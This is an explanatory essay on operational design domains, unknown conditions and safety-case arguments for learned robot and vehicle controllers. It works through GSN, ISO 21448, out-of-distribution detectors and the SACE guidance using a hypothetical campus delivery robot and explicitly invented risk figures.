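# Operational design domains and unknown conditions in safety cases for learned controllers

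## Safety cases, operating domains and unknown conditions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. For automated vehicles and mobile robots, engineers call the description of that environment the operational design domain (ODD). It specifies the conditions under which the system is designed to work, such as places, weather, speeds and other road users. The description matters more when the system has a learned controller, whose mapping from observations to actions is trained rather than written by hand, because nobody can tell from inspecting the trained program what it will do in conditions that training never covered. The people who write the description will also leave some conditions out.

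### The parts of a safety case

Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a graphical notation defined in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, an argument is a connected series of claims meant to establish one overall claim. Narrower claims support broader ones, and evidence, such as test reports and analyses, supports the narrowest. Context defines the terms and specifies the operating environment. Adelard, which makes software for drawing such arguments, describes an assumption as a supporting proposition that has no support within the argument itself.

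A hypothetical robot that carries parcels across a university campus shows the parts in four lines:

- Claim: the robot is acceptably safe when it delivers parcels on the campus.
- Argument: the team has listed the ways in which the robot could hurt someone and has reduced the risk of each to an acceptable level.
- Evidence: brake tests, 50,000 simulated trips and the log of 300 supervised ones.
- Context, with one assumption: paved footpaths, daylight, dry weather or light rain, any number of pedestrians, at most 6 km/h; nobody cycles on the footpaths.

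The remark about cycling is a context assumption, a statement about the environment that the safety case relies on but that its main argument does not prove. When SCSC translates GSN into a second notation, an assumption becomes an ordinary claim with the status "assumed", which is a useful way to think of it. The claim can be false. If students do cycle on the footpaths, every test report may be accurate and the robot may still be unsafe. (Engineers can add a second argument, the confidence argument, that gives reasons to trust such statements.)

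### Why a claim of safety needs a domain

The usual definition of an ODD comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as SAE J3016. Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* quotes it as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". This includes, without being limited to, restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. ASAM, a standards association, gives the example of a motorway chauffeur whose domain is four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions. J3016 also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the domain is unlimited only at level 5, full automation.

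ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, adopts the definition and notes that "designed" there means "specified" (ISO, 2022). An ODD is therefore a written record of what people intend the system to cope with, not a measurement of what it can cope with.

Without such a text, a claim of safety has no definite content. ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the probability depends on the conditions. Write P(c) for the share of trips that take place in condition c. Then

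P(harm) = Σ P(c) · P(harm | c),

where the sum runs over all the conditions in the domain. Suppose that the robot hits someone on one trip in 10,000 when the ground is dry and on one in 50 when it is icy. On a campus without ice the risk is 0.0001 per trip. If one trip in ten meets ice, the risk is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.00209, about twenty times as high, for the same robot with the same software. "The robot is safe" picks out neither number.

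The ODD lists the conditions for this sum, but usually not their weights. For example, it may include light rain without specifying how often it rains. In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) propose estimating such frequencies from the recordings of ordinary production cars, because ISO 21448 calls in several places for statistical information about traffic.

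A system can also leave its domain. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Reaching a safe state requires a fallback, which is the action or simpler controller that takes over after an alarm. A car may hand control to its driver or bring itself to what ISO calls a minimal risk condition. The campus robot can stop, which is a good fallback on a footpath but a poor one halfway across a road. If developers cannot show that the system is safe enough inside the domain, the York guidance suggests restricting the domain further.

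### How a learned controller comes to act

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) describes it in the standard form, as a Markov decision process. For the campus robot, a state s is a list of numbers, such as the robot's position, its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacles. An action a is a steering angle and a motor command. The transition function f gives the next state, f(s, a), and so represents the physics of the robot and its surroundings. The reward r(s, a) is a score that the engineers choose, perhaps +1 on arrival and −100 for a collision. Training draws its starting states from a distribution, μ₀.

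The policy, written π, is the trained rule that chooses an action from the current state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

J(π) = E [ Σₖ γᵏ r(sₖ, aₖ) ],

where k counts time steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation runs over the sequences of states and actions that the policy produces in the training environment. For a robot this is commonly a simulator, where a thousand collisions injure nobody. Once the policy performs well enough, the engineers freeze its parameters and install it in the real machine.

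Conditions that never arise in the simulator add nothing to J, so training does not directly teach the policy to behave sensibly in them. The policy's behaviour there is a by-product of what it learned in other conditions. It may be good, but the training score is no evidence that it is.

The policy outputs an action even in unknown conditions, because it is a function that maps every possible state to an action. In deep reinforcement learning, that function is a neural network, which multiplies and adds its input numbers through a series of layers and produces a result for any numbers in the right format. If heavy snowfall fills the robot's laser readings with phantom obstacles, the network still produces a steering angle, in the same form as on a clear day. It has no output for flagging meaningless readings unless the designers add one. Haider and colleagues describe the resulting failures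 as silent, because the plain algorithm gives no sign of uncertainty about its input.

Conditions can also be unfamiliar when the inputs look ordinary. If the robot carries a parcel far heavier than any in the simulator, its position, speed and distances may all look normal even though its braking distance has doubled. The parcel has changed the transition function without changing the state the robot measures. Haider and colleagues similarly argue that it is reasonable to assume full observability only while the unmeasured properties of the environment stay constant.

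Conditions are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ from those in the controller's training. An OOD detector is a runtime monitor that raises an alarm when inputs or dynamics differ from training by more than a threshold, so that the fallback can take over. Designers must also choose how to measure this difference.

### Four sets of conditions

Everyday talk about a system's "domain" mixes four sets of conditions that are useful to distinguish: those declared in the ODD, those that occurred in training, those in which the controller behaves safely, and those that occur in service. None of these sets has to contain another. Four conditions on the campus are enough to show this.

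| Condition | Declared in the ODD | Occurred in training | Controller behaves safely | Occurs in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet leaves on the path in light rain | yes | no | no | yes |
| Fresh snow | no | yes | yes | no |
| Lamplight after dark | no | no | yes | yes |
| A festival crowd | yes | yes | no | no |

The ODD allows light rain and does not mention leaves, but the simulator had only clean paving, and the robot's wheels slide on leaves. The simulator included snow, so the team used it in training and the policy learned to handle it, but no snow has fallen on the campus since. Late deliveries sometimes end after sunset, outside the declared hours, and the robot can still drive then because it steers by laser. Crowds were in both the ODD and the simulator, but the policy never learned to avoid bumping into people's ankles. The campus has not yet held a festival that would draw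 such crowds. Each column of the table has two "yes" entries, and no two columns have them in the same pair of rows, so none of the sets contains another.

Of the four conditions, wet leaves are the worst for a safety case, because its claim covers them without any supporting data. The lamplight and the crowd show that novelty is a poor indicator of danger. A detector that monitors the robot's camera might raise a false alarm after dark, and would have no reason to warn of the real danger in a crowd. Haider and colleagues state that an unknown situation need not lead to a harmful decision, and that establishing such a link requires further assumptions.

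The table is for explanation, and no engineer could fill it in for a real controller. People can read the declared set, and with good records they can reconstruct much of the training set. They learn which conditions occur in service only one trip at a time. Everybody wants to know the safe set, but nobody observes it directly, since each test samples a single point. Safety is also a matter of degree. A controller fails with some probability in almost any condition, so which conditions belong in the safe column depends on how low a probability we demand.

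Much confusion comes from treating the declared set and the safe set as the same. ASAM's concept paper on ODDs describes the term as the environment in which a vehicle can drive safely, which makes the declared set the safe set by definition. Ryan and McDermid want to separate the two. In their view, an operating domain in human terms works well for physical parts, because engineers build a component for a range of temperatures and a simple sensor shows when the temperature has left that range. It also suits human operators, who see the world much as the designers do. But a neural network works on arrays of numbers, so the conditions it handles badly may differ from those people find difficult. Ryan and McDermid show a photograph of street art on a building that an image-recognition network labelled as a bus. Fog, similarly, may affect the network far less than it affects the people who write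 the ODD.

They conclude that tightening the written domain closes a few gaps at best and may create false confidence, and they would rather probe the trained model to find its actual domain. Their position paper includes no experiments, and they admit they are unsure how feasible the proposal is. But the distinction between the written domain and the actual one seems right, and it holds even if nobody finds a way to map the safe set.

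### Unknown to the analysts, or new to the policy

The word "unknown" is ambiguous because it does not specify who lacks the knowledge. A known unknown is a gap that the analysts have identified but not resolved, and an unknown unknown is a condition that they did not think of. Both terms describe the knowledge of the people who build and assess the system, whereas "out-of-distribution" describes how a condition relates to the policy's training data.

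Whether a condition is out of distribution (OOD) for the policy is separate from whether the team has thought of it. Suppose the campus team expects frost in January but has not yet trained the policy for it. Frost is then OOD for the policy and a known unknown for the team. Now suppose the simulator randomizes the ground's grip on every trip, so the policy has often driven on surfaces as slippery as wet leaves, but nobody on the team has ever thought about leaves. The leaves are then an unknown unknown for the team, although their slipperiness is within the policy's training distribution.

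Usage in the literature is looser. Haider and colleagues use "novel", "unknown" and "OOD" interchangeably for any situation that did not occur during the agent's training. They first describe unknown unknowns as input conditions that nobody considered at design time, and a page later as scenarios absent from training. They also trace unknown situations to three causes: changes in the environment after training, too little exploration during training, and insufficient learning from what the agent did encounter. They class the first as an unknown unknown and the other two as known unknowns, reasoning that tests in the training environment could reveal them.

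That reasoning looks weak. Tests might reveal a condition that nobody has identified yet, and many changes in the environment, such as the January frost, are foreseeable. The classification suits a study of detectors, where the question is whether the training data contained the condition. A safety case also needs to distinguish conditions that analysts have identified from those they have not, because the remedies differ. Analysts can find conditions they have missed by studying hazards, asking people who know the site and reading accident records. A condition that is new to the policy calls for more training or a detector. Detectors are appealing partly because they may react to a condition that nobody listed.

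What analysts do not know also depends on the point in time. ISO notes that a shortcoming in a specification can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle". It gives the example of a specification that omits an uncommon road sign, so that the system cannot process the sign.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 builds the division between known and unknown into its method. The older ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 covers vehicles in which nothing has broken, and its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in the specification or limits of technical capability. Such a weakness causes harm only when a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle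 ahead and brakes. The weakness is in the system's perception, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake.

The standard sorts scenarios, which are sequences of scenes together with the actions and events in them, by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) gives the numbering, from the standard's 2019 edition:

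| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. Identifying a hazard moves it from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating it moves it to area 1. The wet leaves start in area 3. They move to area 2 when a supervisor sees the robot slide, and to area 1 once the team has retrained the policy on slippery ground and confirmed that it now brakes in time. If the team instead excludes leaf-covered paths from the ODD, leaves will still fall on the robot's paths, so the robot needs some way to detect them and stop.

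The two axes are whether a scenario is safe and whether it is known, not whether it resembles the training data. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives samples outside the training distribution as its example of the unsafe and unknown, and samples outside the ODD as its example of the unsafe and known. The campus robot shows that neither example would work as a definition. Lamplight is outside its training data but harmless, and the festival crowd is a hazard inside the ODD that becomes known as soon as a tester notices it.

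According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the standard requires developers to evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly and to use statistics-based testing to show that the risk from unknown ones (area 3) is low enough. They also stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, while the risk depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the harm is. A hundred events that each happen once a century may matter less than one kind of leaf that falls every autumn. A team can therefore move many scenarios out of area 3 and hardly reduce the risk.

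The team also cannot count the hazardous scenarios that remain. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, the risk that remains after all measures, but gives no metric for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects to the procedure's underlying presumption that developers can produce complete enough specifications before deployment. The standard's 2022 edition partly addresses this with a new clause on the operation phase, under which developers must define before release how they will monitor vehicles in the field. They may also have to reconsider the risk if a previously unidentified hazard appears.

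## How the domain and the unknowns enter the safety argument

The safety case for the campus robot makes a conditional claim. Write D for the set of conditions in the domain, A for the context assumptions, and h(c) for the probability of harm on a trip in condition c. The claim then reads:

If c ∈ D and A holds, the average of h(c) over the robot's trips is at most r,

where r is the risk that the university accepts.

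This conditional claim guarantees nothing when its "if" part is false, so it can remain true even if the robot injures a cyclist on a footpath. A team can also make the claim easier to prove by shrinking D, and if D were empty, the claim would hold for any robot, however unsafe. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that safety claims are conditional on the operating context, and this seems unavoidable. But people on the campus care about the risk from the robot in actual operation. To estimate that risk, the team must also establish how often the "if" part is true in service and how the robot behaves when it is false.

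In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, an early safety argument, Bragg and Habli (2018) attached the environment to their top claim as context. They then divided the argument by the state of a system that keeps learning in service. Such a system is in a safe configuration, changing safely to another one, moving to a fail-safe state, or already in that state. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) start from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They divide it into one claim for operation inside the defined context and another for operation outside it, so a developer who follows the pattern has to address both.

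### Three parts of the risk

Conditions inside the domain divide further into those that the analysts have recognized and those that they have not. The total risk per trip is therefore

R = R(recognized) + R(unrecognized) + R(outside),

where each term sums P(c) · h(c) over its own conditions, and P(c) is again the share of trips in condition c. SACE includes a diagram with a red region for the unrecognized scenarios inside the domain. Developers do not assess these scenarios, so they plan no mitigation for them.

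Here is how the sum might look for the campus robot. All the numbers are invented.

| Conditions | Share of trips | Probability of harm per trip | Injuries per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain, recognized | 97% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.97 |
| Inside the domain, unrecognized | 2% | 1 in 2,000 | 10.00 |
| Outside the domain | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | | 11.97 |

Suppose the university accepts five injuries per million trips. A team that evaluates only the conditions on its list finds a risk of about one per million, well below the limit. The actual risk is more than twice the limit, and 84% of it comes from conditions that arise on one trip in fifty. Halving the probability of harm in recognized conditions would reduce the total risk by 4%. If the team could halve it in unrecognized conditions, the total would fall by 42%.

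The team cannot fill in the row for unrecognized conditions, but it can calculate how common those conditions can be without exceeding the limit of five injuries per million trips. Subtracting the other two rows from the limit leaves 3.03 injuries per million trips. If unrecognized conditions are as dangerous as the table supposes, they can make up at most 0.6% of trips, and someone has to give a reason to believe that they stay within that share. An accident-free record over the robot's 300 supervised trips would be weak evidence, because only about six of those trips would be in unrecognized conditions, with an expected 0.003 injuries among them. But a supervisor who writes down every odd condition would have about six chances to extend the list.

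Reclassifying a condition on paper does not change R. Recognizing wet leaves as a hazard moves their term from R(unrecognized) to R(recognized), and excluding them from the domain moves it to R(outside). The total falls only if the robot behaves better on leaves or meets them less often, for example because an operator keeps it indoors in November.

### The confidence argument

Nobody can write a claim about a hazard that nobody has thought of, so R(unrecognized) has no claim of its own in the main argument and enters as a doubt about whether the list of hazards is complete enough. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed addressing such doubts in a separate confidence argument, which covers both the structure and the bases of the safety argument. They held that safety case writers had been mixing the two arguments, and that separating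 them makes the purpose of each clearer and helps keep out unnecessary arguments and evidence.

The confidence argument covers three kinds of assertion, which Haider and colleagues set out as follows:

- Asserted context: the information about the context is valid. For the campus robot, the written domain matches the campus, and nobody cycles on the footpaths.
- Asserted solution: the evidence is valid and has integrity ("solution" is the GSN word for an item of evidence). The team ran the brake tests on the paving that the robot will use, and the log of supervised trips omits none of them.
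- Asserted inference: the reasoning from the lower claims to the higher ones is appropriate. If the team has reduced the risk of every hazard on its list, it really does follow that the robot is acceptably safe.

That last inference fails if the list omits a serious hazard. Wet leaves therefore undermine both the inference and the context, even if every brake test is flawless.

An assurance claim point, drawn as a small black square on a GSN diagram, marks a place where the main argument needs a confidence argument to support it. SACE has one where the operating context enters and another where the list of hazardous scenarios enters. Many of its argument patterns are confidence arguments for points like these, which SACE explains by the importance of managing uncertainty in autonomous systems. In the invented example, ten of the twelve injuries per million trips depend on whether the confidence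 arguments at those two points are sound.

A confidence argument can give good reasons to trust a list of hazards, but those reasons do not measure what the list omits, and the people who write them usually have a stake in the conclusion. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names confirmation bias as a weakness of current practice, along with safety cases that engineers write after the fact or as a paperwork exercise. He thinks a better process will help more than new notations or tools, and proposes a method in which developers look for ways the system may be unsafe. This seems the right approach to a list of hazards, since a reviewer who asks whether the list looks reasonable will probably find that it does.

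### Five steps to a detector

An OOD detector offers some protection against conditions missing from the list, but the team then has to argue that the detector works. Haider and colleagues propose a five-step process and connect each step to the confidence argument.

| Step | What the campus team might decide | Assertion that it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ODD | Paved paths, daylight, light rain, at most 6 km/h | Context |
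| Understand possible unknowns | Something may change how the robot brakes or turns | Context and solution |
| Specify the detector | Compare the robot's movements with predicted ones | Solution |
| Choose the threshold | How large an error raises the alarm | Inference |
| Choose the fallback | Stop, but clear the road first | Inference |

The step about possible unknowns sounds contradictory because, as Haider and colleagues concede, nobody can define specific events that nobody foresees. They instead ask how unknown events could appear in the given task. For an image classifier, a natural choice is to call an image unfamiliar if it belongs to a class that was absent from training. A policy has no list of classes, so its designers must decide what counts as similar to the training data.

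The strictest choice treats every state, transition or episode that did not occur in training as unknown. This permits strong guarantees, since the team has already seen everything the policy may do, but it rules out generalization, and a robot under this rule would hardly leave its garage. Looser choices measure a distance. One is the distance between the current state s and a state s′ from training,

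‖s − s′‖.

Another uses a second trained model, f̂, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The detector measures how wrong the prediction was:

‖f̂(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖.

When the robot carries an unusually heavy parcel, the distance between states stays small, but the robot travels further after braking than f̂ predicts, so the prediction error grows. Haider and colleagues also discuss similarity between whole trajectories, between the meanings of inputs, between expected rewards and between tasks, and say their list is not exhaustive. Each detector can find only the types of anomaly that its notion of similarity captures.

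A mistake about possible unknowns therefore affects more than one part of the safety argument. If the team never considers that the robot's dynamics might change, it will define the context too narrowly and also choose a detector that compares states. The detector may still pass its tests, because the same people design them with the same conditions in mind. The same mistake then undermines both the context and the evidence, so they are not independent grounds for confidence.

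The inference from detector to safety depends on the threshold and the fallback. Let a(c) be the probability that an alarm comes early enough in condition c, and g(c) the probability of harm once the fallback has taken over. If trips with and without alarms are otherwise alike, the probability of harm becomes

h′(c) = (1 − a(c)) · h(c) + a(c) · g(c).

The detector helps only where the fallback is safer than the policy, that is, where g(c) is less than h(c). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that timely alarms occur on 60% of the trips in unrecognized conditions, and that somebody falls over the robot and is injured on one in 20,000 of the trips on which it stops. R(unrecognized) then falls from 10 to 4.6 per million. But if false alarms also stop the robot on 5% of trips in recognized conditions, where the policy was safer than the fallback, R(recognized) rises from 0.97 to about 3.35.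 If R(outside) stays the same, the total falls from 11.97 to about 8.95, which is still above the limit of five. If false alarms stopped the robot on more than about 11% of trips in recognized conditions, the detector would increase the total risk.

A threshold that looks strict can easily produce many false alarms. A detector that checks the robot ten times a second and flags 1% of ordinary readings raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A more permissive threshold reduces false alarms but delays or loses some of the real ones. In Haider and colleagues' experiment with a simulated robot arm, some alarms came only after the critical event.

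Haider and colleagues also write that OOD detection "ensures" that a policy acts only in scenarios comparable to training, so that engineers can reason about all scenarios in the domain, including unknown harmful ones. An ideal detector would achieve this, but the claim is too strong for a real one, and the rest of their process gives reasons to ask how far a given detector falls short.

### SACE inside the domain

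SACE is guidance from the University of York, and its current version dates from July 2026. It covers work before deployment and leaves in-service safety management to other documents. SACE calls the written domain an operational domain model. In the first stage, which concerns the operating context, developers start by defining what the system does autonomously. For example, an office robot may deliver packages by itself while a person loads and unloads them. The developers then define and validate the domain, then the operating scenarios within it, and write an argument that the resulting context is sufficient.

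Much of the difficulty is in choosing how much detail to include. If the domain of the office robot includes "walls" without specifying the material, developers may overlook translucent walls, which some sensors cannot detect. If the domain of a shuttle bus includes "people", they may overlook differences between children and adults. But too much detail produces more combinations of conditions than anyone can analyse.

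The argument pattern for this stage includes the claim that developers have "completely and correctly identified" the relevant scenarios. Elsewhere, SACE acknowledges that an urban street has too many scenarios for anyone to specify them all. Taken literally, the claim is therefore false for the systems that most need it. SACE recommends that experienced people review the scenarios, using simulations to help them understand what they are reviewing, and that developers check the scenarios against field data. This evidence supports only a weaker claim. It gives some reason to think that the analysts searched competently, but it does not bound the probability of the scenarios they missed, which was the quantity that mattered in the invented example. SACE partly acknowledges this gap by treating resilience, the ability to adapt safely to unplanned events, as an important design requirement.

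### SACE outside the domain

A later stage of SACE deals with R(outside). A system can end up operating autonomously outside its domain because conditions change suddenly, as in a flash flood, because it fails to detect the boundary, or because it detects the boundary but nobody is available to take over. The boundary may also be vague. SACE describes an agricultural robot that may work in rain but not in snow, and has to determine when sleet becomes snow.

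Developers must show that the system recognizes when it is leaving the domain, stays sufficiently safe outside it, and remains safe while crossing the boundary in either direction.

Sensors rarely measure the quantities used to define a domain. SACE gives the example of a car whose domain has a maximum rain intensity. The car detects the limit through its automatic wipers, which switch to their rapid setting at a lower intensity than the domain allows. Similarly, a drone that may fly in winds below 15 km/h, with gusts up to 20 km/h, might use a simple limit of 12 km/h. Such margins narrow the conditions in which the system can operate, but they give it a boundary it can detect. Developers also have to check whether the system detects the boundary too early, too late, mistakenly or not at all, and whether it switches back and forth when conditions hover near the limit.

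The strategy for operating outside the domain depends on the machine. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise again, but a car in a storm cannot control the condition that put it outside its domain. SACE gives reasons for caution about handing control to a person, which is often the obvious plan. People monitor machines poorly over long periods and lose skills they seldom use. SACE also cites experiments in which a driver took around 35 seconds to stabilize the steering of an automated car. At 100 km/h, the car travels almost a kilometre in that time.

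SACE acknowledges that even with a good strategy, analysts can examine only those features of the outside world that they can imagine, so R(outside) also contains unrecognized conditions. Boundary monitoring does not reduce R(unrecognized). For example, wet leaves in light rain are inside the campus robot's domain, so even a perfect boundary monitor would raise no alarm. To catch them, the robot needs an OOD detector, which compares conditions with the training data rather than the written domain.

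### Inputs inconsistent with training

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club [SCSC], 2022) includes the objective "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." An earlier version referred to training, test and verification data, but the club changed the wording because that implied supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples.

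An input can be inconsistent with the training data because the data cover the domain inadequately or because somebody uses the system outside its domain. The objective mainly concerns use outside the domain, and the club admits that the two cases are sometimes hard to distinguish. The checks it suggests compare inputs with the data, so they could catch either.

The simplest check stores the smallest and largest value of each input and accepts anything between them. The accepted inputs form a box around the training data, and the box may have large empty regions. Suppose the campus robot trained with light parcels at up to 6 km/h and with heavy ones at up to 2 km/h. A heavy parcel at 6 km/h is inside the box, although nothing like it occurred in training. The check may also reject a harmless input just outside the box. Developers can extend the limits, but a short distance in one dimension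 may matter more than a long one in another, so any extension is hard to justify.

"Tolerated" means the system detects the inconsistency and responds appropriately. It may declare the computation invalid and rely on another part of the system, or substitute the last good value for the input. The club also mentions replacing the odd input with the closest one that is consistent with training. This last option looks dangerous for a controller, because if the closest familiar scene to a snow-covered path is a clear path, the policy will drive as if the path were clear.

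For reinforcement learning, developers must also show that the simulator represents the real world appropriately. The objective sets no numerical limit, and users must justify what counts as appropriate in their own case. Several projects have applied the objectives, but in the 2022 edition the club did not yet consider the objectives "proven through use" and described the justification for them as more theoretical than practical.

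Haider and colleagues find a similar gap in ISO 21448, which they say discusses only vaguely what acceptance criteria for a particular machine-learning method could look like, or how to uncover unknown unknowns. In 2024 they pointed to ISO/PAS 8800, then under development, as an attempt to apply the principles of ISO 21448 to systems with machine learning more generally. UL 4600, which covers the safety of autonomous products, belongs to the same group of standards. The Safety Critical Systems Club compares its own objectives with UL 4600 in an appendix.

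### Detection before and after deployment

So far the detector has been a runtime monitor. Hodge and colleagues reviewed the literature on OOD detection and found uses for it throughout development.

When engineers specify the system, they can also use the bounds of the ODD to decide what the detector should flag. Hodge and colleagues want the detector's requirements to be measurable at this stage, for example a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%, because developers cannot test a requirement for "a robust OOD detector". Engineers also have to design the alarms and the fallback into the architecture from the beginning.

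While engineers collect data, they can use detection methods to look for gaps in the training set and examples that do not belong there. This supports a claim that the data are complete and relevant for the ODD. During training and verification, the same kind of method can reveal regions where the model has learned poorly. The engineers may then gather more data or narrow the ODD. In service, the detector monitors for single anomalies and slow changes, such as the growth of plants around an agricultural robot. If a change lasts, the team may need to retrain the model and the detector and revise the safety case, including the ODD.

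OOD detection has a broader job than identifying when a system leaves its ODD, the role Hodge and colleagues give it. Their own diagram shows why, using the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign with few training images is inside it but poorly represented in the data. Training may also fail to teach the model another sign for which it had enough images. A safety case should therefore specify whether a detector compares inputs with the written domain, the training data or what the model learned, because an alarm rate means little without this information.

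Hodge and colleagues also criticize researchers who treat "in distribution" as a synonym for "safe" and who judge a detector's safety by its accuracy. A detector that is right 99% of the time may still miss the cases that cause serious harm. The review makes a good case that detection is useful at every stage, but it provides weaker evidence that the methods work well enough, because it reports only limited work on verifying them in safety-critical applications.

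### The written domain and the model's own domain

All of this guidance starts with a domain described in human terms. Ryan and McDermid object to this starting point, and their objection is more damaging than a complaint that the list of conditions is too short, because it also applies to the conditions already on it.

"Light rain in daylight" is one condition to the people who write a domain. To a network it is a vast number of different input arrays. If x stands for such an array, or a sequence of them, then

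h(c) = Σ P(x | c) · h(x).

The average of h(x) in light rain may be low even though h(x) is high for a few inputs, perhaps those in which a low sun on wet paving hides the edge of the path. The analysts have recognized light rain, so they count its risk under R(recognized), but they have never noticed the dangerous inputs within it. A hundred successful tests in light rain may include none of those inputs. The line between recognized and unrecognized conditions therefore depends on how finely people describe conditions and on which differences matter to them.

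Ryan and McDermid would still use the human description to design the model. If probing the trained model reveals a gap, engineers would first look for a remedy elsewhere in the system, such as a better monitor or a restriction on use. They would retrain only if the gap poses a severe enough risk and no such remedy is more effective. Ryan and McDermid suspect that the common practice of responding to each gap with more data may have a cost out of proportion to its benefit.

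Their doubts about feasibility are well founded. Somebody has to translate what the probing finds inside the model into real-world descriptions that a safety analyst can use, and a monitor for the model's domain has to distinguish harmless momentary departures from dangerous ones. Their evidence that the written domain creates false confidence is thin. Besides the street art, they cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated car kept reclassifying a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. These cases show that a model can fail on things people recognize easily, but not that engineers with a more detailed ODD trust their systems too much. It seems plausible, though, that a long list with every entry ticked would have that effect.

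The human description is useful for more than design. A university can forbid deliveries after dark, but not in some region of a network's internal representation. Estimates of P(c) also depend on human categories, because weather services record rain and not camera inputs. So does asking a groundskeeper what happens to the paths in autumn, which may be the easiest way to find a missing hazard.

Retraining is another reason to write the domain down. Ryan and McDermid point out that a new version of the model may have a substantially different domain of its own, in which case the engineers have to revise their safety measures. The campus does not change when the team installs new software, so the team can test the old and new versions against the same written domain and check whether the robot still handles the conditions it handled before.

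## Structured analysis of the domain and its gaps

The campus team needs a precisely written domain before it can test two versions of its software against it. "Light rain" could mean drizzle to one engineer and a steady shower to another, while "at most 2.5 mm of rain per hour" gives both the same limit. The team also needs a way to find conditions missing from the document.

### Writing the domain

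ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sorts the operating conditions of automated road vehicles under three headings. Scenery elements are the parts of the surroundings that stay in place, including traffic lights and movable bridges. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and network connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Each heading contains narrower attributes, whose values engineers include, exclude or allow conditionally.

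The headings suit a footpath robot well enough, although it is not a road vehicle. Here is an ODD for one, with 15 attributes and invented limits.

| Heading | Attribute | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | Inner campus | Car parks |
| | Path width | 2 to 6 m | Narrower paths |
| | Gradient | 0 to 6% | Steeper paths |
| | Surface | Asphalt, concrete, brick | Gravel, grass |
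| | Path edge | Lawn, wall, kerb | Open water |
| | Junctions | Path junctions, marked road crossings | Roundabouts |
| | Temporary structures | Market stalls | Building works |
| Environment | Air temperature | 3 to 35 °C | Frost |
| | Wind | Up to 10 m/s | Stronger wind |
| | Rainfall | Up to 2.5 mm/h | Heavier rain, snow |
| | Visibility | At least 200 m | Thick fog |
| | Light | At least 1,000 lux | Dusk and night |
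| | Connectivity | Mobile signal | No signal |
| Dynamic | Other path users | Any number of pedestrians | Cyclists |
| | Robot speed | Up to 6 km/h | Higher speeds |

There is also one conditional rule: in rain, the robot drives at no more than 4 km/h.

Engineers can read such a table in two ways. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a restrictive definition, which admits only what it specifies, from a permissive one, which admits everything it does not exclude. Under the restrictive reading, cobblestones are outside the robot's domain because the table does not list them. This reading is safer, but it only excludes conditions that differ on an attribute in the table. Brick covered in wet leaves still satisfies the entry for surface.

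Skoglund and colleagues use Pkl, a configuration language from Apple, so that software can reject values outside a permitted range. In their template, lane width defaults to 2.7 m. The side of the road on which people drive has no default, so anyone who creates an ODD from the template must choose left or right. When the template does supply a default, the ODD may include a statement about the environment that nobody on the project considered.

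Taxonomies also differ in the attributes they include. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) leaves out wind and temperature to keep the scheme simple. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) adapts the road headings to farming and adds a category for the farm work itself and disturbances such as the dust it raises. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), Mendiboure and colleagues compared several taxonomies and arrived at six top-level categories, one of them for the vehicle's capabilities. ISO covers the vehicle's internal aspects in an annex. The campus table has no row for parcel weight, though a heavy parcel can double the robot's braking distance.

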